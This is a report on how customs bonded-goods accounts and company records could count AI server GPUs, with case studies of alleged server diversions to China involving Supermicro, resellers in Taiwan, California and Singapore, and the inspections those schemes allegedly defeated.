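Taiwan's Customs Act lets an export manufacturer register as a bonded factory. The factory imports materials free of duty, but must declare and pay duty on what it sells in Taiwan. It connects materials to products through a bill of materials, which lists the parts in one unit of a product. If the list for a server has one baseboard, exporting 100 servers writes off 100 baseboards.

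Two official forms on Rootlaw, a Taiwanese legal database, give an idea of the detail involved. *保稅工廠使用非保稅原料統一發票核銷紀錄卡* is a card for writing off materials that a bonded factory bought outside the scheme. It has columns for the product number, the date the product left, the quantity of material per product and the quantity remaining, but none for a serial number. *保稅工廠內銷產品申請依完稅價格扣除使用非保稅原料價格核計關稅分析表* links each product sold in Taiwan to the bill of materials on file with customs. A factory that uses a similar part instead of the listed one has to file a separate bill. Both forms concern non-bonded materials, so they don't show how factories record bonded GPUs, though part numbers are probably the norm there too.

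Bonded factories also take stock periodically. The Customs Administration's website lists annual stocktakes, inventory lists and final settlement statements among the filings for Taiwan's free-trade zones, a related scheme. Companies in the zones can apply to shorten or lengthen the interval between counts. An auditor comparing two plants' stock would have to check that they had counted on the same date.

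Companies do much of the daily checking themselves. In Taiwan's industrial parks, which have similar bonded rules, the Ministry of Economic Affairs requires each company to appoint at least two people with training in bonded goods. The same rules let a company, with customs approval, check some shipments in and out by itself, including those to and from bonded factories. Customs therefore relies on the company's honesty between stocktakes, as a regulator of AI chips probably would.

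The parks also let companies write off certain materials as soon as workers draw them from the store. 行政院公報's *科技產業園區保稅業務管理辦法第八條之一、第二十九條修正總說明* explains an amendment that allows this for consumables and tiny items costing up to NT$5,000, and for short-lived machine parts costing up to NT$80,000. A GPU board costs far more than either limit, but materials for research have no price ceiling. Customs approves those case by case, for a year at a time. A company could therefore write a working GPU off the customs ledger when it sends the GPU to its test lab.

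Taiwan's 2014 amendments to the Customs Act (總統府, *關稅法增訂第二十條之一、第二十八條之一、第八十三條之一及第八十七條之一條文*) require the operator of a bonded warehouse or logistics centre to pay the duty on missing goods, whatever the cause. A bonded factory presumably also has to pay duty on parts it can't account for. The amendments also let customs audit a shipment up to two years after its release, if officers give notice within the first six months.

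### United States foreign-trade zones

In the United States, a foreign-trade zone is a site where a company can store or process imported goods before paying duty on them. eCFR's *Foreign Trade Zones* (2026), part of the online edition of federal regulations, contains the rules for the zones' stock accounts. The zone's operator compares each delivery with its invoice and records the goods under a lot number or a "unique identifier". The identifier can be any letters or numbers that identify the goods, so a part number may be enough in place of a serial number. The operator may account for commercially identical goods on a first-in, first-out basis, and new boards of one model probably qualify.

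The operator must count all the goods at least once a year, unless it counts the stock in parts through the year. It tells customs the date in advance so that officers can attend. eCFR's *Annual reconciliation* (2026) gives the operator 90 days after the end of the zone's year to prepare a report. The report lists, in units, the opening stock, receipts, transfers, closing stock, and upward and downward adjustments. The operator sends customs a signed letter certifying that the report is accurate, but keeps the report itself unless customs asks for it. If a board disappears at the start of the year, about 15 months may pass before the loss appears in a finished reconciliation.

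Under the shortage rule in the eCFR, the operator must promptly report to customs, in writing, any suspected theft and any shortage of 1% or more of a lot or identifier if the missing goods would have been subject to at least $100 in duty and taxes. If the 20 baseboards had gone missing in an American zone, whether the shortage reached 1% would depend on how the operator had grouped them.

| How the operator groups the boards | Share missing | Reaches 1%? |
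|---|---:|---|
| 10,000 boards under one part number | 0.2% | No |
| Lots of 1,000, with all 20 missing from one lot | 2% | Yes |
| One identifier per board | 100% | Yes |

The plant could lose 99 boards under a single part number, or 792 GPUs, before it reached the threshold. The duty condition may matter even more. The United States charges no ordinary duty on most computer parts, although newer tariffs can apply. If a board would have entered free of duty and tax, the operator doesn't have to report its loss promptly unless it suspects theft, even if the missing boards are worth millions of dollars. The operator still has to record every shortage and include it in the annual reconciliation.

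The rules are lighter still for goods with domestic status, which are goods made in the United States and imports that have already cleared customs. For most of these, the operator needn't report a shortage unless it suspects theft. Two identical GPU boards on the same shelf could therefore fall under different rules because one cleared customs before it arrived.

Customs supervises zones through audits, counts and spot checks, and the operator reviews its own system every year. The operator's bond covers unexplained losses, with exceptions for causes such as fire. The maximum fine is $1,000 a day for each violation. A year of fines for one violation would come to $365,000, probably about the price of one or two eight-GPU baseboards. A suspension would hurt a server plant far more than those fines. Customs can suspend a zone for up to 90 days, for example if its records are too poor to tell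 which goods are which, and the board that oversees the zones can extend the suspension.

### Which plants use these schemes

It is unclear which AI server plants use these schemes. Many probably do, because IMMEX would suit assemblers in Mexico that export to American data centres, and bonded status would suit exporters in Taiwan. A regulator with the power to ask should be able to confirm this easily. Annex 24 requires the software to record the company's IMMEX number and the addresses of its plants and warehouses, which would also help an auditor who needs a list of sites.

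A plant in Texas that sells to American customers has less reason to use a zone. A zone lets a company delay duty or avoid it on exports, so a company whose boards enter duty-free has less to gain. If the plant stays outside a zone, its boards clear customs on arrival and the zone rules for counting them do not apply. The last assembly step before an American data centre could therefore be the one with no customs stock account.

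### From one border to the next

Suppose boards leave Taiwan, are built into trays in Mexico and are installed in racks in Texas. The Taiwanese account closes when the boards are exported, a Mexican account opens when they arrive and closes when the trays leave, and an American account may then open. Tracing the boards from Taiwan to Texas would require matching the records of three customs authorities. Invoices could help, since Part B of Annex 24 requires them for shipments and an American zone needs them for deliveries. Commercial import records, which analysts have used to trace one buyer's purchases, contain some of the same information but are less complete.

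Under American rules, when goods move from one zone to another, the sending operator has ten working days to transmit their history. For products made in a zone without a lot system, the history can be a certified statement of their quantity, value, description and identifier. These rules don't extend to a factory in Mexico, but customs authorities could agree on something similar for GPU boards that cross a border.

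Confidentiality is a practical obstacle. American zone operators must protect business information in their records, and a leak is grounds for suspension. A customs officer who discloses such information can lose their job, or be prosecuted if they were paid for it, according to OMB.report's copy of the customs manual. These rules protect companies from competitors, and a regulator of AI chips would want them too. But the regulator would probably need new legal authority to see the accounts, and agreements with the foreign governments whose records it wanted.

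The purpose of the accounts is a harder limitation to overcome, because they exist to show customs whether a part stayed in the country without duty being paid on it. Once a server leaves under a valid declaration, its GPU board is no longer a revenue concern, so the export clears the account whether the server goes to a cloud company or to a smuggler. Part B is a useful start because it records a customer and a destination country, but the customer may be a reseller.

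The accounts are still better for counting units than anything investors can see. They follow the goods a factory handles, so they should include GPUs on consignment, which are missing from the assembler's revenue. Any assembler in these schemes must already be able to produce opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock, or figures very close to them. The figures may not be accurate, but an assembler that can produce them can't easily argue that counting accelerators is impractical.

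Adding serial numbers would be a fairly small change, because Part B of Annex 24 already requires a brand, model or serial number for machinery that a factory imports for its own use. A Mexican plant may therefore have to record the serial number of a soldering machine, but not the serial numbers of the GPU boards it builds into servers.

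## Supermicro's accounts and its diverted servers

Customs accounts cover goods only as far as the border. Supermicro, the Californian server maker, is the best-documented case of what happens to servers after that. The company has had trouble with regulators and auditors over its accounts for years, which raises doubts about whether it can count what it ships. Federal prosecutors also say that insiders helped a customer send Supermicro servers to China. Even a perfect count of shipments might not have shown who received those servers.

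### Early revenue and weak controls

Charles Liang, his wife Sara Liu and Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw founded Supermicro in 1993. In 2006 the company pleaded guilty to illegally exporting servers and other equipment to Iran, according to *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026). In 2018 Nasdaq delisted the company for failing to file its financial reports on time.

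Two years later Supermicro paid $17.5 million to settle with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC found that the company had booked revenue too early, in some cases when goods had reached a warehouse but not the customer. Liaw left the company and its board during this affair. He returned as an outside consultant in May 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*).

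In October 2024 Supermicro's auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned in the middle of an audit and wrote that it could no longer rely on management. A new director, Susie Giordano, led an investigation for the board with a law firm and forensic accountants. She found no evidence of fraud or misconduct, but the investigation recommended that the company immediately replace its chief financial officer, David Weigand. Gerut notes that Weigand was still in the job 20 months later.

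Giordano also reviewed 11 export transactions that EY had flagged. According to the company, she saw no sign that anyone there had tried to get around export controls or knew that products might be diverted. Prosecutors now say a large diversion scheme was under way that same year. Giordano may still have been right about the 11 transactions, which were only the ones EY had noticed. A review of paperwork is also unlikely to expose a false end user if the buyer and the salespeople wrote it together.

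The next auditor, BDO, gave its opinions in February 2025, in the delayed annual report for the year to June 2024. BDO found that the accounts followed American accounting rules, CFO Dive reports, but gave an adverse opinion on the company's internal controls over financial reporting. These controls are meant to keep errors out of the accounts, for example by setting who may change a record and who has to approve it. BDO could accept the figures without trusting the controls because an auditor can make up for weak controls by checking more invoices and stock directly.

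In a quarterly filing in May 2026, Supermicro reported progress on the weaknesses but said they "remain unremediated" as of 31 March. Wright, an accounting expert, told CFO Dive that it was surprising for such a problem to last more than a year, and that a company's figures can't be relied on while it lasts. The second claim seems too strong, since BDO accepted Supermicro's figures. But it is a fair warning about any number that no outside auditor has checked, and none is known to check Supermicro's GPU counts.

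### What bad accounts say about unit counts

Booking revenue early mainly gets dates wrong. If an auditor takes shipments from the sales ledger, servers booked as sold but still in a warehouse look like a surplus in one quarter and a shortage in the next, the reverse of the late entries described earlier. The error cancels over the two quarters. Using the warehouse's dispatch records would also remove it, because they show when servers left, regardless of when the sale was booked. A history of early revenue is therefore weak evidence that servers went missing, though it is a good reason to ask for transport papers.

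Weak controls could be more serious. If staff can change stock records without approval or a trace, a thief inside the company could make the records match the remaining stock, and the material balance would show no loss. The adverse opinion covers financial reporting as a whole, so it doesn't make clear whether Supermicro's stock records have this fault. Either way, NVIDIA's records of the GPUs it sold to Supermicro provide an outside check, because altering Supermicro's records wouldn't change them.

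Clean accounts would also be weak evidence that no servers were missing. Financial auditors look for errors large enough to matter to investors, and a common rule of thumb sets that threshold at half a percent of revenue. Supermicro's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $21.97 billion, so an auditor using that rule would tolerate errors of up to about $110 million. At an assumed $300,000 for an eight-GPU server, that is about 370 servers, or nearly 3,000 GPUs. The company could lose that many and still get a clean opinion. A regulator of AI chips would need a much lower threshold, set in units rather than dollars.

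Diverted servers may cause no error in the seller's accounts. If a customer orders, pays for and receives servers, the revenue is real even if the customer lied about their destination. After the criminal charges, Supermicro's own investigators found no evidence that the possible diversion had made its financial statements unreliable. That finding is plausible, but it doesn't help establish where the servers went.

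### The charges and the pleas

A federal grand jury in Manhattan indicted three people on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed the indictment two days later. Each faced separate charges of conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government.

| Defendant | Role at the time | Response to the charges |
|---|---|---|
| Wally Liaw | Co-founder, director and senior vice-president of Supermicro | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in March 2027 |
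| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | Manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office | Has not appeared in court |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside contractor and broker | Pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 |

Sun pleaded guilty on Thursday 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited by Freifeld (2026) in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and the judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

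Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, one more than the March indictment contained. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that the fourth was conspiracy to obstruct justice. Prosecutors must have added it after the indictment, perhaps in the newly unsealed court documents on which MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* is based.

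The plea settles Sun's guilt, but an American jury may not treat it as proof that Liaw or Chang is guilty. A conspiracy requires at least two people, so if the plea is sound, someone else must have taken part. That person could be Liaw, Chang, or one of the brokers or buyers whom prosecutors haven't named.

The evidence is strongest for what Sun did, including at a warehouse in December 2025. Prosecutors say that Sun helped prepare fake servers there and misled a government inspector (Prior, 2026). The obstruction count probably concerns that episode. The prosecutors' allegations about what Liaw and Chang did inside Supermicro have not been tested in court, and Liaw denies them.

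### The alleged route

Prosecutors say the buyer, which they call Company-1, is in Southeast Asia. They say Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at Company-1 what to order. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own site in Taiwan, which sent them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in plain boxes for shipment to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. False documents named Company-1 as the end user.

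The servers contained NVIDIA H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, which require a US licence for export to China. Prosecutors say neither the defendants nor Supermicro had one.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but the U.S. Department of Justice describes the total that reached China only as "massive quantities". News reports often merge the two figures, and several say that the defendants conspired to divert the whole $2.5 billion. That may turn out to be true, but based on the published figures, the total diverted could be anywhere from $510 million to $2.5 billion.

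Reports also differ on when the scheme began. Freifeld says around 2024, while China Economic Review gives October 2023. Both could be right if the planning started a few months before the first orders.

Outsiders can't easily convert these sums into a number of servers. In a single announcement, an FBI official spoke of "hundreds" of diverted servers and prosecutors described "thousands" of fake ones. At an assumed price of $300,000 to $500,000 each, $510 million would buy 1,000 to 1,700 servers, so "hundreds" is probably too low even for those few weeks. Prosecutors have little need for an exact number, since the crime is the same for 900 servers as for 1,700, but anyone estimating how many GPUs are in China does need one.

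Those weeks in spring 2025 should have stood out. The $2.5 billion averages about $24 million a week over two years, while the $510 million in roughly three weeks averages $170 million a week, about seven times as much. Gerut reports that Company-1 also grew into one of Supermicro's 15 largest customers. Fast growth was normal for buyers of AI servers at the time, so the surge alone proved nothing, but it was a good reason to ask where all the machines were running.

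### How the holds came off

As Company-1's purchases grew, Supermicro's compliance team, which was responsible for following export law, apparently put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang took steps to have the holds lifted and to weaken the audits. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see, and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Chang also allegedly helped to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

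If this is true, the compliance team raised concerns about the right customer but did not prevail. Liaw was a founder, a director and the head of business development, and few compliance officers could hold up a large order for long against someone in that position. The team also depended on colleagues in Taiwan for access to the customer. Even excellent rules on holds may not prevent this problem, because the people with the most to gain from a sale usually outrank the people who can stop it.

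A simple remedy would be to let only someone outside the sales side, such as the independent directors, lift a hold on a shipment, and to record who lifted it and why. Under Supermicro's new arrangement, however, the chief compliance officer, DeAnna Luna, reports to the general counsel, who reports to Liang, the chief executive. The independent directors received the findings of the two reviews that followed the indictment, but that doesn't give them a say in each shipment. For a regulator, the cheapest safeguard may be to require a copy of every hold and release, so that an executive who wanted to overrule the compliance team would know the government could read about it.

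Checking the leases was sensible because servers need a lot of power. At the same assumed prices, $2.5 billion buys about 5,000 to 8,300 servers. Each needs roughly 10 kilowatts, so running them all would take 50 to 80 megawatts before cooling, as much as a large data centre. But a lease is only a promise of space and can be forged. Electricity bills are better evidence, and a letter that the auditor gets directly from the data centre's owner or the power company would be better still, because the customer never handles it.

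### Two visits to the warehouse

Supermicro audited Company-1 in August 2025. Prosecutors say that by then the real servers had gone to China and the defendants had put thousands of non-working replicas in a rented warehouse for the auditors to find. In December, officials from the Commerce Department, which runs American export controls, came to do their own post-shipment check. Before they arrived, Sun and a broker allegedly put out some of the same replicas and changed their labels and serial numbers. Surveillance cameras filmed the two at work.

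The replicas defeated a simple count. An inspector finds as many boxes as the buyer's books list, so the material balance is zero even though the warehouse holds no real servers. Replacing new GPUs with dead ones in a factory store would defeat a count in the same way.

Reading the serial numbers would normally be the next step, but prosecutors say the defendants had prepared for that too, by changing the stickers. The relabelling suggests that Supermicro or the government had a list of serial numbers to check against, since the defendants would otherwise have had little reason to do it. The list was probably accurate, but the stickers no longer identified the right servers.

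A stronger check is to open some of the boxes, look for the GPU boards and, if possible, switch the servers on and read the electronic identifiers. A non-working replica can't answer. The inspector needn't do this for every server. If a share f of the boxes contains replicas and the inspector picks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one replica is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

as long as the sample is small compared with the warehouse.

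| Share of replicas | 1 box opened | 10 boxes opened | 30 boxes opened |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| One in ten | 10% | 65% | 96% |
| One in a hundred | 1% | 10% | 26% |

If prosecutors are right that the real servers had gone, properly opening a single box in August would have revealed it. A small team could open thirty boxes in a day or two, which would catch most frauds large enough to be worth attempting. The method is weak only against small thefts, which a complete scan of electronic identifiers is better at detecting.

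These percentages apply only if the inspector chooses the boxes. If the customer chooses ten servers for testing, all ten will be real, and the test won't show whether the rest are. The allegation about a "friendly" auditor is therefore more worrying than the replicas, because better equipment wouldn't help an auditor who didn't want to find anything, or one whom the customer and a manager kept away from most of the building.

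Inspectors also can't usually run AI servers in a warehouse, because it seldom has the power supply, but they can still open the lid and look inside. Government inspectors abroad usually need the host country's agreement and an appointment, which gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. According to the Justice Department, the relabelling happened before the inspection, so somebody evidently knew it was coming.

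Servers bought in April and May were supposedly still boxed in storage in August, and some were supposedly still there in December. This was a warning sign, because AI servers lose value quickly as new models come out, and a buyer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them normally wants them running within weeks. Such a delay can have an innocent explanation, such as a data centre that opens late, but an inspector who finds a warehouse full of packed servers months after delivery should ask for more proof than usual and come back soon.

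The Justice Department's announcement describes only an attempt to pass the December inspection and doesn't make clear how the visit ended. Liang later wrote that the scheme had deceived federal authorities as well as Supermicro. Even if the inspector was deceived, other investigators had uncovered enough for prosecutors to obtain their indictment about three months after the visit.

### The company's answer

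Supermicro isn't a defendant. On the day the court unsealed the indictment, the company acknowledged its links to the three people in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Liaw resigned from the board the next day, and the company cut its ties with all three. In a letter that Supermicro (2026) published later in March, Liang described the company as a victim of elaborate schemes that had deceived its compliance team.

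That fits the prosecutors' account fairly well. They say the defendants staged the replicas to deceive Supermicro's compliance staff, which would have been pointless if the whole company had been involved. But Liaw was a founder, a director and one of the company's most senior managers, and Gerut quotes Brian Burke, a lawyer who has led many internal investigations, as saying that such people embody a company's "heart and mind".

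The independent directors hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the forensic accountants AlixPartners to investigate. Supermicro (2026) announced on 20 August that the investigators had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew about the alleged scheme. They also did not find that Supermicro had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties or places. The company dismissed or disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct, and the board adopted all the independent directors' recommendations on export compliance.

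The wording of these findings is narrow. "Current" leaves out Liaw, who had left five months earlier. "Directly" and "known" leave out sales through a company like Company-1, which, as far as anyone has said, was not on a list of restricted buyers. The findings and the indictment could all be true. The investigators looked at the transactions in the indictment and at those of "a selection" of other customers. Supermicro hasn't published how they chose the selection or how many servers they traced to a data centre. The number of servers traced would be the most useful result for anyone trying to count GPUs.

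Outside investigations continue. Gerut reports that a federal grand jury demanded documents from Supermicro in June and that the SEC has asked for records about customers, including Company-1. Liaw's lawyer argued that the grand jury material could help the defence, and the court moved the trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Taiwanese authorities are pursuing a separate case that involves Supermicro staff.

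### Which record was wrong

If the allegations are true, most of the records along the route were probably correct.

| Record | Correct? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Servers shipped from the American plant | Apparently | The servers were built and left |
| Servers passing through Taiwan | Apparently | They went through Supermicro's own site |
| Servers delivered to Company-1 | Apparently | Company-1 received them before sending them on |
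| End user | No | The real customers were in China |
| Servers in the warehouse | No | The inspectors were looking at replicas |

Nothing in the charges suggests that Supermicro miscounted its shipments. Prosecutors can name a sum for a period of about three weeks, which suggests that somebody kept usable records of what went to Company-1 and when. This is weak evidence about Supermicro's counting in general, since the criminal case concerns only one customer. But it is some evidence that an assembler with poor financial controls can still know how many servers it sold.

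If prosecutors are right, the end-user record was the first to fail. It was false from the day of the order, and later documents all repeated it. The identity check in the warehouse should have caught the lie, but at best it did so late. A regulator with perfect unit counts from the American plant, the Taiwanese site and Company-1 could have compared all three, found no difference and closed the file.

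The same reports might also have helped by showing the regulator that a little-known company had taken delivery of thousands of AI servers, and roughly how much electricity those servers should be using. Supermicro's compliance team seems to have had that information and acted on it, until its superiors allegedly interfered. Liaw or Chang would have found it harder to overrule an outside regulator, but the regulator would still have had to send someone to open the boxes.

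## Resellers in the Taiwan, California and Singapore prosecutions

Many servers are resold after they leave the assembler. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung announced charges over 130 Supermicro servers that a distributor had ordered for a trading firm. The servers contained B300 GPUs, a recent Blackwell model, and the end-user papers listed a rented site in Taiwan as the location of all of them. Prosecutors say 74 went to customers in China and customs officers stopped the other 56 (Taipei Times, 2026).

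### The 130 servers in Keelung

Prosecutors count servers rather than GPUs. A B300 server usually has eight GPUs, which would put the order at 1,040 GPUs, of which 592 allegedly reached China and 448 stayed in Taiwan. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) describes the servers as graphics processing units, so a reader who took it literally would count only 74 GPUs in China.

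Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) breaks the order into three deliveries.

| Delivery | Servers | GPUs | Alleged outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| First | 2 | 16 | Both to China |
| Second | 64 | 512 | All to China |
| Third | 64 | 512 | 8 servers to China, 56 stopped |
| Total | 130 | 1,040 | 74 servers to China, 56 stopped |

Of the 66 servers in the first two deliveries, 50 went through Indonesia and 16 went straight to China. The eight servers in the third delivery went through Japan and Hong Kong. These figures add up exactly, so somebody along the route probably kept good shipping records.

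The buyer was Flying Tiger, a Taiwanese server trader. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports, citing DIGITIMES, that Flying Tiger declared itself the end user and that Albatron, a listed distributor of Supermicro products, placed the order on its behalf. Supermicro therefore dealt with a distributor it already knew, and its knowledge of Flying Tiger came mainly from documents.

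### A site that could not run the order

Buyers of B300 servers must be on an NVIDIA whitelist, document who will use the servers and for what, and agree not to resell them. For large orders, staff from NVIDIA and Supermicro must also visit the site. Focus Taiwan and ABC News say the visit is required for more than eight servers, while 王 (2026), in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*, puts the threshold at eight or more. An order for 130 servers needed a visit under either threshold.

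The declared site belonged to Chief Telecom, which rents out space for servers. Prosecutors say the defendants knew the site had too little electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers. Assuming 14 kilowatts each, the servers would need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. A competent inspector could compare that load with the site's supply in an afternoon.

NVIDIA approved the order anyway. According to 王, Chang, a manager at NVIDIA's Taiwan office, emailed senior colleagues that the checks were complete and asked them to approve the sale. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of hiding that Flying Tiger was short of money and that a Chinese company was paying for the servers.

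The threshold worked, since it required a visit. If the allegations are right, the check failed because NVIDIA's head office took one employee's word for the result. A letter from the data centre's owner would have been good evidence in the case of Company-1, but it might not have helped here, because prosecutors have also charged a project manager at Chief Telecom. Evidence from the power company, or from the bank that handled the payment, would have come from outside the group of people accused.

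### Eight defendants or nine

Prosecutors charged eight people over the exports and a ninth in a related case about money taken from Albatron, so headlines give both eight and nine as the total. The eight worked at seven firms, which together covered most of the export route.

| Firm | Part in the sale | People charged over the exports |
|---|---|---:|
| NVIDIA's Taiwan office | Approved the buyer and the site | 1 |
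| Supermicro's Taiwan branch | Sold the servers | 2 |
| Albatron | Distributor | 1 |
| Flying Tiger | Buyer and declared end user | 1 |
| Chief Telecom | Declared site | 1 |
| Chance See | Customs clearance | 1 |
| Long Wins | International trading company | 1 |

The ninth defendant, surnamed Ho, runs Quintai Electronics and allegedly issued four false invoices that helped hide the proceeds and take about NT$39 million ($1.2 million) out of Albatron. Albatron's chief executive and one of the Supermicro managers face charges in both cases. Focus Taiwan reports that the person in charge of Flying Tiger was still wanted in August and was not among those indicted.

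An auditor counting accelerators at resellers would probably start with a distributor like Albatron, because a listed company has to keep proper accounts. But if prosecutors are right, Albatron's chief executive was willing to put false invoices into its books, so an auditor would also want Supermicro's figures, even though the invoices don't show that Albatron's server count was wrong.

Prosecutors charged the eight with breach of trust and forgery. Breach of trust means betraying the interests of someone whose affairs you handle, and the victims here are presumably NVIDIA and Supermicro. None of the reported charges is for breaking an export rule, although Taiwan has its own export controls. The prosecutors want the maximum of five years for Chang and three others. According to 王, Albatron's chief executive and Ho have confessed, and the prosecutors asked the court to be lenient with them.

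Both charges depend on deception. A trader who resold servers without signing an end-user statement would be much harder to convict of forgery. A duty to report sales could therefore help even against resellers who lie, because the false report would itself be an offence.

Prosecutors put the illicit gain from the 74 servers at about $21.2 million, or $287,000 per server. Focus Taiwan calls this "proceeds", but it looks low for the full price of a B300 server, and the Chinese wording in 王 suggests profit. Either way, the sum helps explain why people took the risk, and it is large enough to pay for a lot of false paperwork.

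### What stopped the last 56

Flying Tiger had declared that the servers would stay in Taiwan. Customs officers noticed irregularities while the last 56 were on their way to a company in Japan, and *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) confirms that the export papers named Japan as the destination. SETN's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* traces the whole case to a drugs investigation. Both accounts may be true, since a search in one case can lead customs officers to look harder at a shipment in another. Neither account describes anyone finding the servers by comparing unit counts.

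Comparing Supermicro's records with customs records could have found the servers much earlier. Supermicro had a list of 130 servers that were supposed to stay in Taiwan, and Taiwanese customs had a declaration for each export. If customs had held the serial numbers of those servers, it would have had reason to stop any that turned up at a port, whatever destination was declared, and might have caught the first batch instead of the last.

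The comparison would depend on an honest export declaration. The head of Chance See, a firm that cleared goods through customs for other firms, is among the accused. A customs agent in the scheme could have misdescribed the servers or left out the serial numbers. Customs officers would then have had to open the crates, as the inspectors should have done in Company-1's warehouse.

The people at Supermicro may have known where the servers were going without comparing any records. Prosecutors say that during the second delivery, one of the two Supermicro managers hinted to the other that he knew the servers were going to China, and that they agreed to share the proceeds. Supermicro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of the two managers, who have since left the company.

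### EarthMade and the servers sent to Malaysia

Federal agents in California arrested Greg Lui on 1 October 2026. Lui owns EarthMade Computer, a small technology company near Los Angeles that resells servers. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China from 2023 to 2024, using false paperwork and shipping through third countries. Prosecutors say the declared destinations were in Malaysia and Singapore.

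*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one order in which Lui allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. That is about $281,000 per server, a plausible price for eight-GPU machines at the time, so the shipment probably held 216 GPUs. Prosecutors haven't published a total in units, but at the same price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 GPUs. The true number is lower if the $300 million includes EarthMade's markup.

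EarthMade also received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, enough to buy about 630 servers at $281,000 each. Shipping companies normally collect money for moving goods and have no reason to pay for them. The bank that received the money could have noticed this pattern without knowing anything about GPUs, and the money-laundering charge against Lui may well be based on it.

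The manufacturer of the 27 servers would have found it harder to notice. The Justice Department hasn't named it, though EarthMade's website offers many Supermicro machines and one from Dell. If a manufacturer or distributor sold the servers to EarthMade in California, its records show a domestic sale that needed no export licence. EarthMade then became the exporter, and American exporters generally have to file an electronic declaration for shipments this valuable, giving the quantity, value and final recipient, and keep their records for five years. A government analyst could have counted EarthMade's declared exports from those filings, and the count could have been right even though the declared recipients were false.

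Somebody in Malaysia asked where the 27 servers were. Prosecutors say that one of Lui's co-conspirators later told a Malaysian official that they had gone to a buyer in China. In the arrest announcement, an FBI official said that Lui had sold to the Chinese government, but the published details of the indictment mention only buyers in China. Lui faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two conspiracy charges and up to 10 for smuggling, while Taiwanese prosecutors are seeking five years for Chang.

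### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore's case concerns Dell and Supermicro servers worth about $390 million. At $300,000 to $500,000 each, that is 780 to 1,300 servers, or roughly 6,200 to 10,400 GPUs. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reports that police arrested several people accused of misleading the suppliers about the end users.

Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and that the authorities didn't yet know whether they had stayed there. Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States for help tracing them. Shanmugam said the servers might contain NVIDIA chips but did not confirm it. Police had opened the investigation after an anonymous tip, not at another government's request, and were treating the case as fraud against the suppliers rather than a breach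 of American export controls.

As in the Keelung case, the suspected crime is lying to the seller. Singapore's police had at least two records to compare: the end-user statements given to Dell and Supermicro, and the export papers for Malaysia. They couldn't tell from either whether the servers had later left Malaysia. To find out, they would need Malaysian export records or a visit to where the servers were supposed to be.

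Singapore also shows that invoices can be badly misleading about where GPUs are. NVIDIA billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but a senior official there said that chips shipped to the country made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. An analyst who located GPUs by billing address would therefore count more than 20 times as many there as were shipped. Most of the gap is probably unrelated to smuggling, because large companies often pay through an office in one country and take delivery in another.

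### The Sharetronic invoices

Outsiders learned of 308 servers in China only after they had arrived. Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents out AI servers, billed them to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for about $92 million in May and June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, which is based on a Bloomberg investigation, lists 276 Supermicro and 32 Dell servers. No prosecutor has charged Sharetronic over them.

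The invoices came from the records of China's tax authority. Sharetronic had offered AI servers as collateral for bank loans and gave redacted invoices to a credit agency. Most of the documents described the servers only in general terms, but Bloomberg saw two that named the models.

The model names are enough to estimate the number of accelerators, though not their type. Both models take eight, so the 308 servers should hold 2,464. The Supermicro model takes NVIDIA's H100 or H200. The Dell model can also hold NVIDIA's less powerful H20 or accelerators from AMD and Intel. All of these accelerators required an American licence for export to China at the time.

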